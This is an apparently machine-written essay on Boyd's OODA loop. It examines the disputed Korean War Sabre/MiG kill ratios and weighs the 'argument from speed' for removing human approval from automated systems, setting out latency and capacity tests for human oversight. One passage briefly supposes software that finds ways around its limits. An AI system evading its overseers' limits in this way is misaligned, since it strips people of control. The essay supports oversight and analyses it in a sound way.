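# The OODA loop and the argument from speed: can people oversee fast AI systems?

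## Boyd's loop, the argument from speed, and two ways an overseer can be too slow

The OODA loop is a model of how people make decisions in a contest. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, four steps that each side repeats until the contest ends. John Boyd, a fighter pilot and later a colonel in the United States Air Force, developed the model from the 1970s onwards, first for air combat and then for war in general. People cite it most often for the claim that the side that completes the steps faster wins.

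People have since applied the claim to artificial intelligence. A program can flag a target, cut a network connection or place a trade faster than a person can read what it is about to do. If speed decides who wins, a person who must approve each action looks like a handicap, and commanders and companies have a reason to reduce or remove that person's role. How good that reason is depends partly on what Boyd's model describes and partly on how long people take to check and stop machines.

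### Boyd and the four steps

Boyd served as an enlisted man in the Army Air Corps from 1945 to 1947 and as an Air Force officer from July 1951 to August 1975, and died in March 1997 at seventy (Hammond, 2012, *The Essential Boyd*). He published very little and spread his ideas through briefings, slide lectures that could run over several days. In one of them, preserved as a transcript, he told a class of Marine officers that he had not set out to work on strategy (Boyd, 1989, *Discourse on Winning and Losing*). He had been worrying about fighter designs, noticed a pattern, and came to think that it held outside air combat too, even in business.

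Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, traces the Marines' concept of maneuver warfare to Boyd. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), a manual on command and control that the service still lists as current, describes the four steps of his loop in plain terms. To observe is to take in information about one's own state, the surroundings and the enemy. To orient is to turn that information into a picture of what is going on, using estimates, assumptions and judgment. The decision may be a snap reaction or a deliberate plan. Besides the action itself, the last step includes passing on the order, supervising the people who carry it out and watching the results, which leads back to observing.

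A pilot sees a glint above and behind (observe), judges it to be an enemy fighter diving to attack (orient), chooses to turn hard left (decide) and moves the stick (act). The turn has changed the situation, so the pilot looks again.

Orientation is the step shaped by experience, training and culture, and Boyd made it central to the much fuller diagram he drew in 1995. If the pilot has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, a quick decision and a sharp turn only make the pilot act on the mistake sooner. In the notes to its manual, the U.S. Marine Corps calls the loop a simplification that leaves out many interactions within and between the steps.

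### From dogfights to a rule about tempo

Boyd's claim about speed predates the name "OODA loop". *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (Boyd, 1976) was a briefing dated 4 August 1976, about a year after he retired, and a small contract with NASA prompted it. It was about what he called fast transients. A fighter has energy in the form of height and speed; it gains energy by climbing or accelerating and loses it in a hard turn. Until about the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on gaining energy. Boyd wanted an aircraft that could also shed energy, and could switch between gaining and shedding it faster than an opponent while turning inside that opponent.

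On the next chart, Boyd wrote that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries", or inside their time scales. A force that did this would seem ambiguous to the enemy and so cause confusion and disorder. The essay *Fast transients*, which reproduces these lines, points out that Boyd had moved a long way between the two charts, from engineering to psychology. He had a precise definition of quick change for aircraft but not yet for armies, and the essay names that as the most important question he left open. The evidence first offered for the loop was the Korean air war, in which American Sabres fought Soviet-built MiGs.

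In the 1976 version, the faster side wins because its tempo means the opponent can no longer tell what is happening, rather than because it shoots first.

The U.S. Marine Corps put the claim more strongly. A note in *Warfighting*, its central statement of doctrine, credits Boyd with the view that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle", until events overcome the slower side. The note cites his unpublished 1987 lecture slides. The command and control manual makes nearly the same claim in its main text. An earlier edition of *Warfighting*, quoted at the head of a chapter in the Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control*, described a "tremendous, often decisive advantage" for the side that consistently decides faster.

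William Lind, a civilian reformer who worked with Boyd's ideas, explains in his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* (1985) why the faster side's advantage should grow. By the time the slower side acts, the faster side is already doing something else. Suppose one force needs ten minutes for a cycle and its enemy needs thirty. By the time the enemy acts on what it saw, the first force has acted three times, and the enemy's orders fit a situation that no longer exists.

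On those figures alone, though, the slower side is equally out of date at every decision. It falls further behind only if something makes its next cycle worse, such as when confusion lengthens the cycle or a mistimed attack uses up troops it will need in an hour. The Marine manuals assume that this happens. It may well happen often, but the assumption is about how people and organisations behave under pressure and does not follow from the figures.

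The same manuals also qualify the advice to be fast. *Warfighting* says that relative speed is what matters, and warns that no force can keep up a high speed indefinitely, so combat alternates between fast and slow periods. The command and control manual describes a constant tension between acting quickly and reducing uncertainty. Gathering information takes time, and the other side may already be moving in the meantime, but a commander who always chose speed would always act with less information.

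### The argument from speed

Price describes the approach built on tempo and initiative as dominant in American and Western military thinking since at least the years after Vietnam. Anyone who now wants to argue for taking people out of an automated system can therefore start from a premise that many officers learned in school. Set out in steps, the argument from speed runs like this:

1. In a contest, the side that completes its loop faster wins.
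2. Machines complete the loop faster than people do.
3. A human step in an otherwise automatic loop sets the pace of the whole loop.
4. Rivals will drop the human step.
5. Therefore we must drop it too, or lose.

The third premise is the easiest to defend. If the machine's part of a cycle takes one second and a person's approval takes 59, the cycle takes a minute. Making the machine ten times faster saves 0.9 seconds, while halving the person's time saves 29.5. Each improvement to the machine leaves the person responsible for a larger share of the delay, which increases the pressure to shorten the human step. But this holds only where the machine has to wait for a person in every cycle, because a person who sets the rules in the morning and reads the log in the evening doesn't lengthen the cycle.

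The first premise is much more open to dispute, including among people who admire Boyd. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, by self-described maneuverists, defends him by arguing that he cared about relative tempo and understood that it differs from merely acting faster. The Marine Corps Association's *Adapt or Die* is more critical of the doctrine, objecting that *Warfighting* treats time only as frequency, instructs Marines only to be faster than the enemy, and leaves out the length of a conflict, the timing of opportunities and the order of events. A side can lose because of any of these even if it cycles through the loop quickly.

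A cruder objection comes from Tom Kratman, a novelist and former infantry officer. In *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, he recalls a fencing lesson in which he kept getting ahead of his teacher's moves until the teacher swore and knocked him to the floor. He argues that a pilot is a poor model for an army. A pilot can act at once, but one wound can end the fight. Mud, fear and cautious subordinates get in the way of a general's orders, but the general can lose one per cent of the force and carry on. If he is right, being a step behind is deadly for a pilot but may be quite bearable for a corps. The piece is a polemic on his own blog and offers no measurements, but the objection still has force against anyone who generalises from single combat to large organisations without giving a reason.

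The strength of the second premise depends largely on the step of the loop. In many settings, computers plainly observe, decide and act faster than people. Their advantage in orientation is less clear, because a quick answer doesn't help if the computer has misread the situation. In 1996 the U.S. Marine Corps wrote that human judgment, intuition and imagination were far superior to the analytical capacity of the most powerful computer, and that command and control should not aim to reduce the role of people. Boyd told his class in 1989 that people fight wars and machines are only tools. Neither statement supports the argument from speed. But both are decades old, and how well a machine reads a situation should be tested anew for each task.

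The fourth premise is a forecast about other people, and it can be self-fulfilling. If two rivals each expect the other to remove human approval, and each removes its own as a precaution, both end up without it even if both would have preferred to keep it. Secrecy makes this worse because neither can easily show the other that it still requires human approval.

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also requires that the delay from a human step do more harm than the mistakes the step would have caught. Supporters of the argument tend to leave this premise unstated. It will be true of only some systems, and knowing how fast a system runs isn't enough to tell which.

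### Opponents and overseers

The U.S. Marine Corps says that the loop applies to any two-sided conflict, but supervising one's own system is not such a conflict. A manager who oversees a trading program is not trying to beat it and, unlike a duellist facing an opponent, can decide before it starts how fast it may go and what it may do. A pre-set limit is a rule of this sort, which people fix in advance and which then slows, caps or halts a system automatically. People may spend a month agreeing on the limit, but once it is in place, it takes effect at machine speed.

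An overseer can be far slower than a machine and still control it, just as a general who takes days to write rules of engagement controls what a soldier does in two seconds. The Marine manual allows for this, since it says that in any organisation with several decision makers, several loops run at once, at different levels and not necessarily at the same speed.

Boyd's reasoning suggests a worry that is missing from the argument from speed. He wanted to act faster than the enemy could understand, so that the enemy would rely on an outdated picture and give orders that no longer fit the situation. A system that acts faster than its own overseers can understand puts them in the same position.

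The separation is not always clear. Many of the systems in question are themselves in a duel. A missile battery defends against something that will arrive in a minute or so and that its owners cannot delay, so a limit that slows the battery helps the attacker. The argument from speed is most persuasive here. Even so, people can often restrict the area a weapon covers or the kinds of target it may engage, and these restrictions need not slow its response to permitted targets. The other hard case is software that finds ways around its limits. Its overseers then face something like an opponent, and they need limits that the software cannot alter.

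Three phrases describe people's role in an automated system. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot take an action until that person approves it, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if the person has no part once the system has started. For example, a bank might use software to freeze cards after suspicious purchases. With a clerk in the loop, the software proposes each freeze and waits for approval. With a clerk on the loop, it freezes cards at once, and the clerk can undo a freeze or switch the software off. With the clerk out of the loop, the bank turns the software on and it freezes cards without the clerk watching or intervening.

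The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how oversight is arranged, not how well it works. A clerk who approves every proposal after a glance is still in the loop, and a supervisor whose off switch takes effect an hour too late is still on the loop. Two simple tests give a better indication of whether the person makes a difference.

### The latency test

The first way to be too slow is to stop the system after the damage. Response time runs from the start of a fault until a stop takes effect. It has four parts, because somebody has to notice the fault, work out what is wrong, decide to stop the system and then carry out the stop. Time to harm runs from the same starting point until serious or irreversible damage. A stop prevents the harm only if

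detection + diagnosis + decision + carrying out < time to harm.

Suppose a faulty payment system sends 50 wrong, irreversible payments a second, and its team needs ten minutes (600 seconds) to stop it. By then, 30,000 payments have gone out. If the owners had limited the system to one payment a second, the same team would have stopped it after 600. If they had instead capped it at 100 payments before it needed new permission, it would have sent 100 in two seconds and then waited, however long the team took to respond.

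A limit of this kind increases the right-hand side of the inequality, the time to harm, without making people respond any faster. Suppose the company can absorb at most 1,000 wrong payments. At 50 a second, the time to harm is 20 seconds, and no human team will respond in time. At one a second, it is 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, which leaves the ten-minute team more than six minutes to spare.

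The human decision, which is the focus of the argument from speed, may take up only a small part of the response time. If the team spends seven of its ten minutes noticing the fault, two diagnosing it, half a minute deciding and half a minute carrying out the stop, then automating the decision still lets 28,500 payments through. A better alarm that cuts detection from seven minutes to one lets only 12,000 through, with a person still making the decision.

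If the system's ordinary work requires 50 payments a second, limiting it to one a second cuts its output by 98 per cent, which a company in a competitive market will not accept. A cap set too near the normal level of business halts the system on busy days when nothing is wrong, and staff learn to let it continue without checking. Limits also cover only what their designers thought to count. A cap of 100 payments does not protect a company that a single large payment could ruin. When one action can do the harm, the time to harm is close to zero, so even an alert overseer on the loop cannot prevent it. The owners can instead forbid that action or require someone to approve it beforehand.

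### The capacity test

Requiring approval beforehand avoids the latency problem, since nothing happens until a person says yes, but there may be more proposals than people can properly check. Review capacity is the number of a machine's actions or proposals that the available people can properly check in an hour. The number of reviewers needed is the number of proposals per hour multiplied by the hours each check takes.

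If a system makes 600 proposals an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, each hour's proposals take 1,200 minutes to check, which requires 20 reviewers working without a break. If each check takes 20 seconds, the total falls to 200 minutes and four reviewers can manage it. The organisation saves 16 salaries, but each proposal gets a sixth of the attention. On paper, a human approves every action in both cases. But in 20 seconds a reviewer may have time to read the machine's recommendation but little else, which makes automation bias more likely, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

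Understaffing first causes a queue. Ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each proposal clear 300 of the 600 that arrive each hour. After an eight-hour shift, 2,400 are waiting, and the newest of them will wait another eight hours. No organisation in a hurry will tolerate that for long, and the cheapest remedy is for everybody to check faster, which weakens the oversight without anyone having to decide to weaken it.

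There are other remedies. The U.S. Marine Corps opens its chapter on theory with a remark by the military historian Martin van Creveld that an organisation lacking the information a task requires has only two options. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can redesign the task to need less information. He was writing about armies, but his point applies reasonably well to a review desk. The system's owners can hire more reviewers or give them better tools, or they can reduce the number of proposals that need a person's review.

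Suppose that 480 of the 600 hourly proposals are small and easy to undo. The system carries those out under a pre-set limit, and people check the remaining 120 for two minutes each. That takes 240 minutes of work each hour, which still requires four reviewers, but each of the proposals most likely to do harm now gets a full check. This depends on correct sorting, because a dangerous proposal classed as routine takes effect without prior review. For the 480 routine actions, the staff have moved from in the loop to on the loop, so the latency test applies again, and somebody has to know how long the team would need to notice a mistake and undo it.

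## Sabres and MiGs over Korea: the evidence first offered for the loop

The first premise of the argument from speed is that the side with the faster loop wins. Boyd's main evidence for it in his early briefings was the air war over Korea. Soviet-built MiG-15 jets appeared there in November 1950, and American F-86 Sabres fought them until the armistice in 1953. In its final report on the war, the American air command in the region gave the Sabre a kill ratio of ten to one, or ten MiGs destroyed for each Sabre lost to a MiG. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* describes how historians have since cut that figure heavily. Some of them think the two sides came close to a draw.

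### Boyd's puzzle and his answer

The Sabre's ten-to-one kill ratio seemed odd to Boyd because the MiG was in many ways the better aircraft. It could fly higher than the Sabre and, as Boyd told a class of Marines in 1989, out-climb and out-accelerate it. It was also better at holding a long turn, though the advantage in the tightest momentary turn depended on the conditions. The air command attributed the result to tactics, better pilots, and better guns and sights. Boyd agreed that the Americans had generally trained more, but he did not think training could account for so large a margin. In 1977 he gave the ratio as 11 to 1, rounded from a range of 10 to 14.

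Boyd found his answer by comparing the aircraft at each step of the loop. The Sabre pilot sat under a bubble canopy, a clear dome that gave him a much wider view than the MiG pilot had. The MiG was smaller and so harder to spot, but Boyd thought the canopy more than made up for this. Seeing more gave the Sabre pilot a better picture of the fight, and American training improved that picture further, so he had a better basis for his decisions. To carry them out, he had fully powered hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering in a car. The Sabre could switch from a turn in one direction to a turn in the other faster than the MiG could.

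Suppose a MiG attacks from behind. The Sabre breaks right and the MiG follows. If the Sabre stays in that turn, the MiG can win. But if the Sabre reverses to the left, the MiG takes longer to roll and keeps turning right for a moment. A few of these reversals, which pilots call a scissors, put the MiG in front, where the Sabre can shoot at it.

Sabre pilots already knew that the canopy and controls helped them. Boyd argued that both let a pilot complete a cycle sooner, and that the MiG pilots became disoriented because they could not keep up. One difficulty is that the E and F models of the Sabre had a new hydraulic system that made them more responsive than the earlier A model, so some of the pilots who contributed to the kill ratio flew without the full advantage that was supposed to explain it.

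### How the ratio shrank

Several writers repeated the example. The journalist James Fallows used it in *The Atlantic* in 1979, William Lind gave the ratio as ten to one in his 1985 handbook, and the strategist Colin Gray cited the same figure when he praised the loop as grand theory. Robinson thinks belief in an outstanding Sabre victory probably did more than anything else to spread the loop. He accepted the figure himself in a 2021 book attacking Boyd, but changed his mind after the historian Michael Hankins told him it was almost certainly wrong.

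A kill ratio is easy to inflate by undercounting losses or overcounting kills. The historian Thomas Cleaver found that the US Air Force did not record a Sabre as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. By 1952, he adds, officials accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even when nobody had seen the MiG crash, explode or break up, or its pilot eject. He compares the pressure on commanders to report kills with the body counts of the Vietnam War.

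Later estimates vary widely. Walter Kross, an Air Force officer, reported in 1985 that the ratio had been 4.9 to 1 up to December 1952 and 20 to 1 in the last six months of the war, after the Russian pilots had left. Werrell, in *Sabres Over Mig Alley*, arrived at 8.2 to 1 for the whole war and 13 to 1 for 1953. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who trusted records of equipment losses more than victory claims, put it at about 5.8 to 1. Cleaver gave two ranges in the same book, 1.3–1.5 to 1 and 1.1–1.3 to 1. Michael Napier declined to give a figure. He thinks that comparing the two aircraft directly distorts the picture of the air war, because Sabres in Korea fought only MiGs, while MiGs also fought bombers and many other kinds of fighter.

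Sabre combat losses recorded under other causes cannot alone explain the gap between Cleaver and the others. The National Interest's *Korean War Battle* gives Dildy and Thompson's counts as 566 MiGs destroyed by Sabres and 224 Sabres lost, about a hundred of them in air combat. The Russian historian Igor Seidov finds the number of losses outside combat suspiciously high. But even if MiGs had shot down all 224, the ratio would still be 2.5 to 1. For it to fall to 1.5 to 1, the Sabres must also have destroyed no more than 336 MiGs, unless the total of 224 is too low. The dispute is therefore at least as much about how many MiGs the Sabres destroyed as about Sabre losses, and the number of MiGs remains unsettled.

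Dildy and Thompson also divided their estimate by opponent. The Sabres destroyed only 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet formations, the 303rd and 324th Fighter Aviation Divisions, but about nine for each loss against all the other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units. Combined with the overall count, those ratios imply that the Sabres destroyed roughly 57 MiGs from the elite divisions for 41 losses, and roughly 509 from the other units for 56 losses. About nine in ten of the MiGs they destroyed therefore came from the weaker units.

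This counts against an explanation based on canopies and controls. The elite pilots also flew MiG-15s, with the same restricted view and slow response to the stick, and they nearly held their own. The comparison is imperfect because those divisions left early in 1952 and the Americans later had more Sabres. Still, a difference of more than six to one between opponents in the same type of aircraft suggests the pilots mattered a great deal.

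Pilots who fought early in the war remembered it as an even contest. Captain Dick Becker, who flew Sabres in 1951, was certain that in the first year "we fought them to a draw". James Jabara, an American ace, told a Royal Air Force audience in March 1952 that the Americans lost one jet for every MiG they shot down. Hollway's popular history *October 6, 1951* puts the loss ratio that October at about two to one against the Sabres, when some 75 of them faced more than 500 MiGs.

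Boyd arrived in Korea on 27 March 1953, four months before the war ended, and flew 29 missions; a typical tour was 100. Stalin had died three weeks earlier, ceasefire talks had reopened, and the remaining Soviet pilots had become reluctant to risk their lives. Robinson argues that Boyd had little reason to doubt the official kill ratio because he saw only this part of the war. This is a reasonable guess about what Boyd thought.

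### Other reasons for the Sabres' success

Most of the competing explanations have little to do with who completed a cycle faster. The Soviet air force, for example, rotated whole units rather than individual pilots, so when the elite divisions went home, no veterans stayed to teach the newcomers of the 97th and 190th Divisions. Napier thinks this sharply reduced the new divisions' effectiveness.

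Sabre pilots also waited above airfields in China and dived on the newcomers' MiGs as they took off or landed, a practice known as hawking. Seidov attributes almost half the losses of the two new divisions between January and August 1952 to these attacks. The Soviets eventually moved two regiments to airfields further back so they could patrol over the forward ones. The rules allowed American pilots into Chinese airspace only in pursuit, but according to Werrell, almost all the aces broke the restrictions, with help from their commanders.

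A MiG just leaving the runway has little chance to exchange manoeuvres with an attacker. The claim that the faster loop wins becomes very hard to test if every kind of surprise counts as a faster loop, though one could argue that an ambush is a way of getting inside an enemy's loop.

In a 1955 report for the University of Chicago, Dennis Strawbridge and Nannette Kahn found that the Air Force had credited Sabre pilots with many kills in which they never opened fire and the MiG pilot lost control, then crashed or bailed out. Robinson links many of these cases to a fault that Russian pilots called *valezhka*, in which a MiG at extremely high speed would flip over and enter a dangerous spin. He concludes that such losses had nothing to do with the loop.

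That goes a little too far. In 1989, Boyd described how a person who is overloaded and whose life is at stake starts "coming unglued". A pilot who pushes a MiG past its safe speed while trying to shake off a Sabre may crash because of bad design, panic, or both, and we can't tell which from a count of MiGs that crashed without being hit.

Boyd left out some differences in American equipment. Later Sabres had a gunsight that used radar to measure the distance to the target. Many pilots said it helped them shoot down MiGs in the last six months of the war, while others thought it too complicated and unreliable to justify its weight. Werrell counts it among the American advantages, along with flight helmets and suits that protected pilots in hard turns. Better aim could increase kills even if pilots saw, decided and turned no faster.

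Secrecy also saved some Sabres. The Soviet government did not want to admit its pilots were fighting, so it forbade them to cross the coastline or fly near the front, where they risked capture. Seidov argues that a great many damaged American aircraft escaped by heading out to sea.

The ratio also leaves out what each side was trying to do. The MiG pilots' task was to stop bombers, and on most days they avoided the Sabres altogether. Cleaver judges that they ended the Americans' ability to bomb at will throughout North Korea. China accepted losses to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience. But the MiGs did not venture far south, and the official historian Y'Blood, in *MiG Alley*, stresses that the communist air forces never gained air superiority despite having many more jets. He credits the skill and training of the pilots on the United Nations side. Boyd had found a similar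 explanation insufficient when he believed the ratio was 11 to 1, but a ratio of six to one or less leaves much less to explain.

### Spiller's critique and the flight tests

Roger Spiller, who taught at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, questioned the Korean evidence long before these histories appeared. In an unpublished critique, he wrote that the loop had its foundation in the fights between Sabres and MiGs. He noted that nobody had openly challenged the data, but that classified information might call the conclusions into question. According to Spiller, Boyd said he knew of this information and discounted it. Spiller sent Boyd a copy of the critique. *Opportunity Lost* (Brown, 2021) dates it to about 1981 and reproduces Boyd's reply in the margin. Boyd wrote "No" and explained that the loop "came from work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests" of the YF-16 and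 YF-17, two prototype fighters of the early 1970s.

Boyd also noted that the information was the University of Chicago's work on the war. Robinson suggests that Boyd may have meant the report on MiGs that crashed without a shot being fired, or an earlier one on the gunsight. Either way, Boyd knew by then that someone was examining his example. Robinson finds that Boyd stopped quoting a ratio during the 1980s, though he continued to present the Sabre as the better aircraft.

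The flight tests are a more promising source of evidence than the war. By Boyd's 1989 account, several groups had computer simulations meant to show which prototype would be better in air combat, and he made them name the winner before they saw the flight data. They were right in some areas and wrong in others, and could not work out why. Boyd thought the simulations had left out the quick changes between manoeuvres that the test pilots were making, such as shedding energy on purpose to get an opponent out in front. He said he saw the same thing in the Sabre's success over Korea only after this.

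Asking for predictions first was good practice, because nobody could then adjust the explanation to fit the result. But Boyd gave the class no figures for how often the simulations failed, or how much they improved once somebody added the missing manoeuvres. The tests also concerned what an aircraft could do when its pilot moved the stick. They make it plausible that quick transitions help in a dogfight, which many pilots would accept anyway, but they don't show that the pilot who decides sooner wins.

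None of the Korean kill ratios rests on a measurement of how long anyone took to decide. A fair test would keep the aircraft, pilots, numbers and starting positions the same and change only the time between seeing and acting. In Korea, all of these varied at once. Even Boyd attributed the Sabre's advantage to seeing more and to controls that responded faster. He claimed that its pilots had a better basis for their decisions, not that they decided faster. A person still made every decision in the cockpit. The example therefore gives little support for speeding up a system by shortening the human decision.

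Robinson goes further and treats the loop's absence from the recent histories of the air war as evidence against the theory. This is weak evidence, since historians can describe a fight well without using a theorist's terms, and leaving the loop out does not mean they tested the theory. He does accept that many fighter pilots still find the loop useful.

### Brown's defence of Boyd

In an earlier book, *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Robinson made the much broader accusation that Boyd had built his theory of war on the dishonest memoirs of German generals from the Second World War and on the work of the British writer Basil Liddell Hart. In 1979 and 1980, Boyd and his associates questioned two of those generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, whose answers contradicted many of their questioners' assumptions. According to Robinson, Boyd ignored this testimony and left his theory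 unchanged.

Brown, a Marine Corps officer who has transcribed Boyd's lectures, replied that Robinson had the history of the loop backwards. Robinson had traced the idea to Boyd's combat experience in Korea and mentioned the prototype tests only in an endnote. Boyd's marginal note contradicts that account, though he wrote it in answer to a critic, when he had a reason to play down Korea. But his 1976 briefing on quick transitions already began from the design of fighters, about five years before Spiller's critique, which makes Brown's version more likely.

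Brown concedes that the interviews with the German generals raise "entirely valid questions" about a theory that relied on their ideas. But he objects that Robinson judged Boyd's response mainly by a recorded briefing from 1978, before the interviews took place. Boyd revised his slides constantly. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 versions of his main briefing, several of them later than the interviews, and 44 versions of his other briefings, all from after 1980. Robinson could hardly prove deliberate deception without examining them. Still, the number of versions doesn't show that Boyd changed his mind about the Germans. When he gave his Marine class examples of superior tempo in 1989, the first was still the German blitzkrieg against the French, and the second was the Sabre against the MiG.

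Brown's evidence is stronger on Liddell Hart. In a recording from around 1986, Boyd called Liddell Hart's book "a lot of garbage" and mocked its reasoning as circular. By Brown's count, Boyd named him six times in the 1989 lecture, compared with 37 for the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and 46 for the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Brown also objects that Robinson repeatedly attributes Lind's opinions to Boyd, although the two men often differed.

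*Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of the lectures, so readers can now check more of this themselves. In the foreword, Grant Hammond complains that people have widely misread the loop as a way to win by speeding up. None of this restores the Korean evidence. Brown wrote his review while Robinson still believed in the ten-to-one ratio, so they were arguing about where Boyd got his idea, and neither was yet asking whether the Sabres had won by anything like that margin.

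## What a "faster loop" means, and whether the claim can be tested

No record exists of how long anyone in the Korean air war took to decide. Even with such a record, a historian testing whether the faster side won would first have to settle when a loop begins, when it ends and whose loop to time. Boyd never wrote down answers to these questions, and the only diagram he drew of the loop makes them harder to answer.

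### The circle and the 1995 diagram

Boyd's own drawing of the loop looks quite different from the circle of four ordered steps that most people know. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Richards (2025) recalls receiving a pencil draft from Boyd in early 1995, with a note asking him to turn it into a computer graphic. They discussed it for months, mostly the arrows inside the orientation block. Boyd finished the accompanying slides in January 1996. The phrase "OODA loop" stood by itself on only five of the 319 slides he had made before then, and he defined it on none of those five.

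Air University's *Errata*, a corrected printing of the diagram, has the headings observe, orient, decide and act from left to right. Under observation, Boyd put unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of one's own interaction with the environment. These all feed forward into orientation, the largest block, where he linked five elements to one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. He labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", and drew feedback from both back to observation.

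Two more arrows leave orientation, each labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action and skips the decision. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road uses this route, because years of driving have linked the sight to the response. The other arrow goes back to observation, because what people expect affects what they look for and notice.

In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards (2020) argues that in a contest most actions should take the direct route. A team that has trained together and sees the situation the same way can act without waiting for orders. The full circuit, with its hypothesis and test, is mainly for inventing new actions and learning whether they work, and a good organisation runs both at once. He would still keep explicit decisions where nuclear weapons or money are involved.

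It is hard to say how long such a loop takes. The driver needs perhaps a second to brake, but the response depends on years of practice, so timing only that second leaves out most of what made it possible. An army that wants its soldiers to react faster might train them for longer, which lengthens one part of the process to shorten another.

Richards also claims that Boyd never described the loop as a sequence in any of his presentations. But the same paper says that Boyd informally described it very much like the circle in his briefings. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the website where Richards's account of the drawing appeared, says he was still doing so in 1989. The circle is therefore a fair record of what Boyd told audiences for many years, even if he later changed his mind about it.

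### Storr's division

Jim Storr, a British officer, concluded that there is "no OODA loop", in a passage that Richards takes from Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* (2005). A division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers, apparently needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. If it worked through the steps in order, its loop would last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War and other recent operations reacted far faster. Storr's explanation is that armies observe, orient and act continuously, rather than waiting until they have acted to observe again, and that somebody makes a decision now and then.

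His figures also show how much depends on the definition of a faster loop. Suppose the division plans its next operation while it carries out the current one. Each operation still takes 36 hours from the start of planning to the end, but the division now begins a new one every 24 hours, using information that is 12 hours old. Suppose its enemy plans in six hours and needs 36 to carry out the plan. The enemy acts on fresher information but begins a new operation only every 36 hours. The enemy has the faster loop if we go by the age of the information, but the division does if we count operations per week.

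Storr's example is a good argument against the circle as a description of how an army works, but a weaker one against the claim that speed helps. He relies on the observation that divisions reacted quickly, so he must think a division's reaction time is measurable. A historian could drop the loop and ask whether the side that responded sooner to a particular event, such as a breakthrough, tended to win.

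The claim is also hard to test because an army has several levels of command. Boyd wanted the faster rhythm of the lower levels to fit within the slower rhythm of those above, so an army has no single loop time to compare with its enemy's. If one army's platoons react faster than the enemy's but its general reacts more slowly, an analyst who knows the result can find a level at which the winner was faster, whichever side won.

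Storr also denied that the loop describes fighter pilots. In a passage from his book, quoted by a reader below Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, he writes that the biographies of aces "show almost no trace of iterative behaviour in combat". They seem to have understood the situation intuitively, then decided and acted at once. Beakley, who flew combat missions over Vietnam, replies that a trained pilot brings nearly all of his orientation with him. Sighting the enemy supplies the rest, so the four steps happen almost simultaneously. They become separate again when the pilot is in a slower aircraft and has to work out how to escape.

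This fits the 1995 diagram well, and Storr's aces are good examples of its direct route from orientation to action. But Beakley adds that it is irrelevant if the process is too fast to observe. The steps can occur without being observed, but anyone who claims that the pilot with the faster steps wins needs some way to tell which pilot was faster.

### Quickness instead of speed

Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, thinks people have confused speed with what Boyd came to call quickness. In Spinney's *Speed versus Quickness* (2015), side A plans to attack one place and spends months persuading side B that the attack will come somewhere else. A can check whether B believes the story and adjust it. B normally has the faster loop, so when A attacks, B rushes to the wrong place sooner than a slower force would have, then realises its mistake and may panic. Spinney says Boyd would have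 credited A with the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of the action.

Spinney's historical example is the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton to make the Germans expect a landing near Calais, and they could read German codes well enough to see that Hitler's command believed it. The Germans held back armoured reinforcements long enough for the Allies to establish themselves ashore. Yet Spinney describes the Allied ground forces as slower and more methodical than the Germans in the fighting itself.

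Richards agrees that faster is not always better. A deceiver often wants the victim to decide quickly, before the false impression wears off. His business example is the contest between Honda and Yamaha in the late 1970s, when Honda introduced 113 motorcycle models in 18 months and Yamaha introduced 37. Richards asks what would have happened if nobody had bought the new models, and argues that Honda won because each round taught it more about what customers wanted and how to influence them. Without that learning, a company releasing models faster would only have wasted money more quickly.

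He recommends first getting inside the opponent's loop, for instance by deception or surprise, and speeding up once the opponent is confused. To show that timing also matters, Luft's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) cites General MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, which drew China into the war and led to several defeats.

These replies damage the argument from speed. If B replaced its commanders with software that reacted instantly to the same false reports, it would reach the wrong place even sooner. Someone who accepts Spinney's example cannot argue that a human step is a handicap merely because it takes time. The person performing that step might ask why the Patton army never seems to move.

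These refinements make Boyd's theory more sensible but also much harder to refute. If the fast side wins a battle, a supporter can say that its speed confused the enemy, so it was inside the enemy's loop. If the slow side wins, the supporter can say that it must have controlled the pace, so it had the quicker loop. William Lind goes further in a response posted beneath Kummer's *A few thoughts on "Speed versus Quickness"* (2025). He suggests that the Taliban beat the Americans with an extremely slow loop, because they could leave the war to the next generation and the Americans eventually had to go home. That may well be why they won, but if a loop can win by being fast, quick or extremely slow, we can't use its length to predict the winner.

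Richards comes close to making the claim true by definition. Boyd listed confusion, panic and collapse among the effects of getting inside an opponent's loop. According to Richards, if you can produce these effects, you are operating inside the loop, however you draw it. The statement that getting inside the loop causes confusion is then circular, because causing confusion is part of what counts as being inside the loop.

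Boyd did not always make the distinction between speed and quickness that his friends make when explaining his ideas. In a 1987 briefing that Richards quotes, he said a faster tempo lets a side "fold adversary back inside himself" until the adversary can no longer keep up. Richards concedes that Boyd may have oversimplified a little here.

The Normandy case suggests how to test the revised claim. The Allies could read German messages before the landing, so they did not have to infer German confusion from their own victory. A researcher could record what each side believes before a battle or war game, compare those beliefs with the facts, and predict that the side with the more accurate beliefs will win even if it acts more slowly. If the better-informed side lost as often as it won, that would be evidence against the claim.

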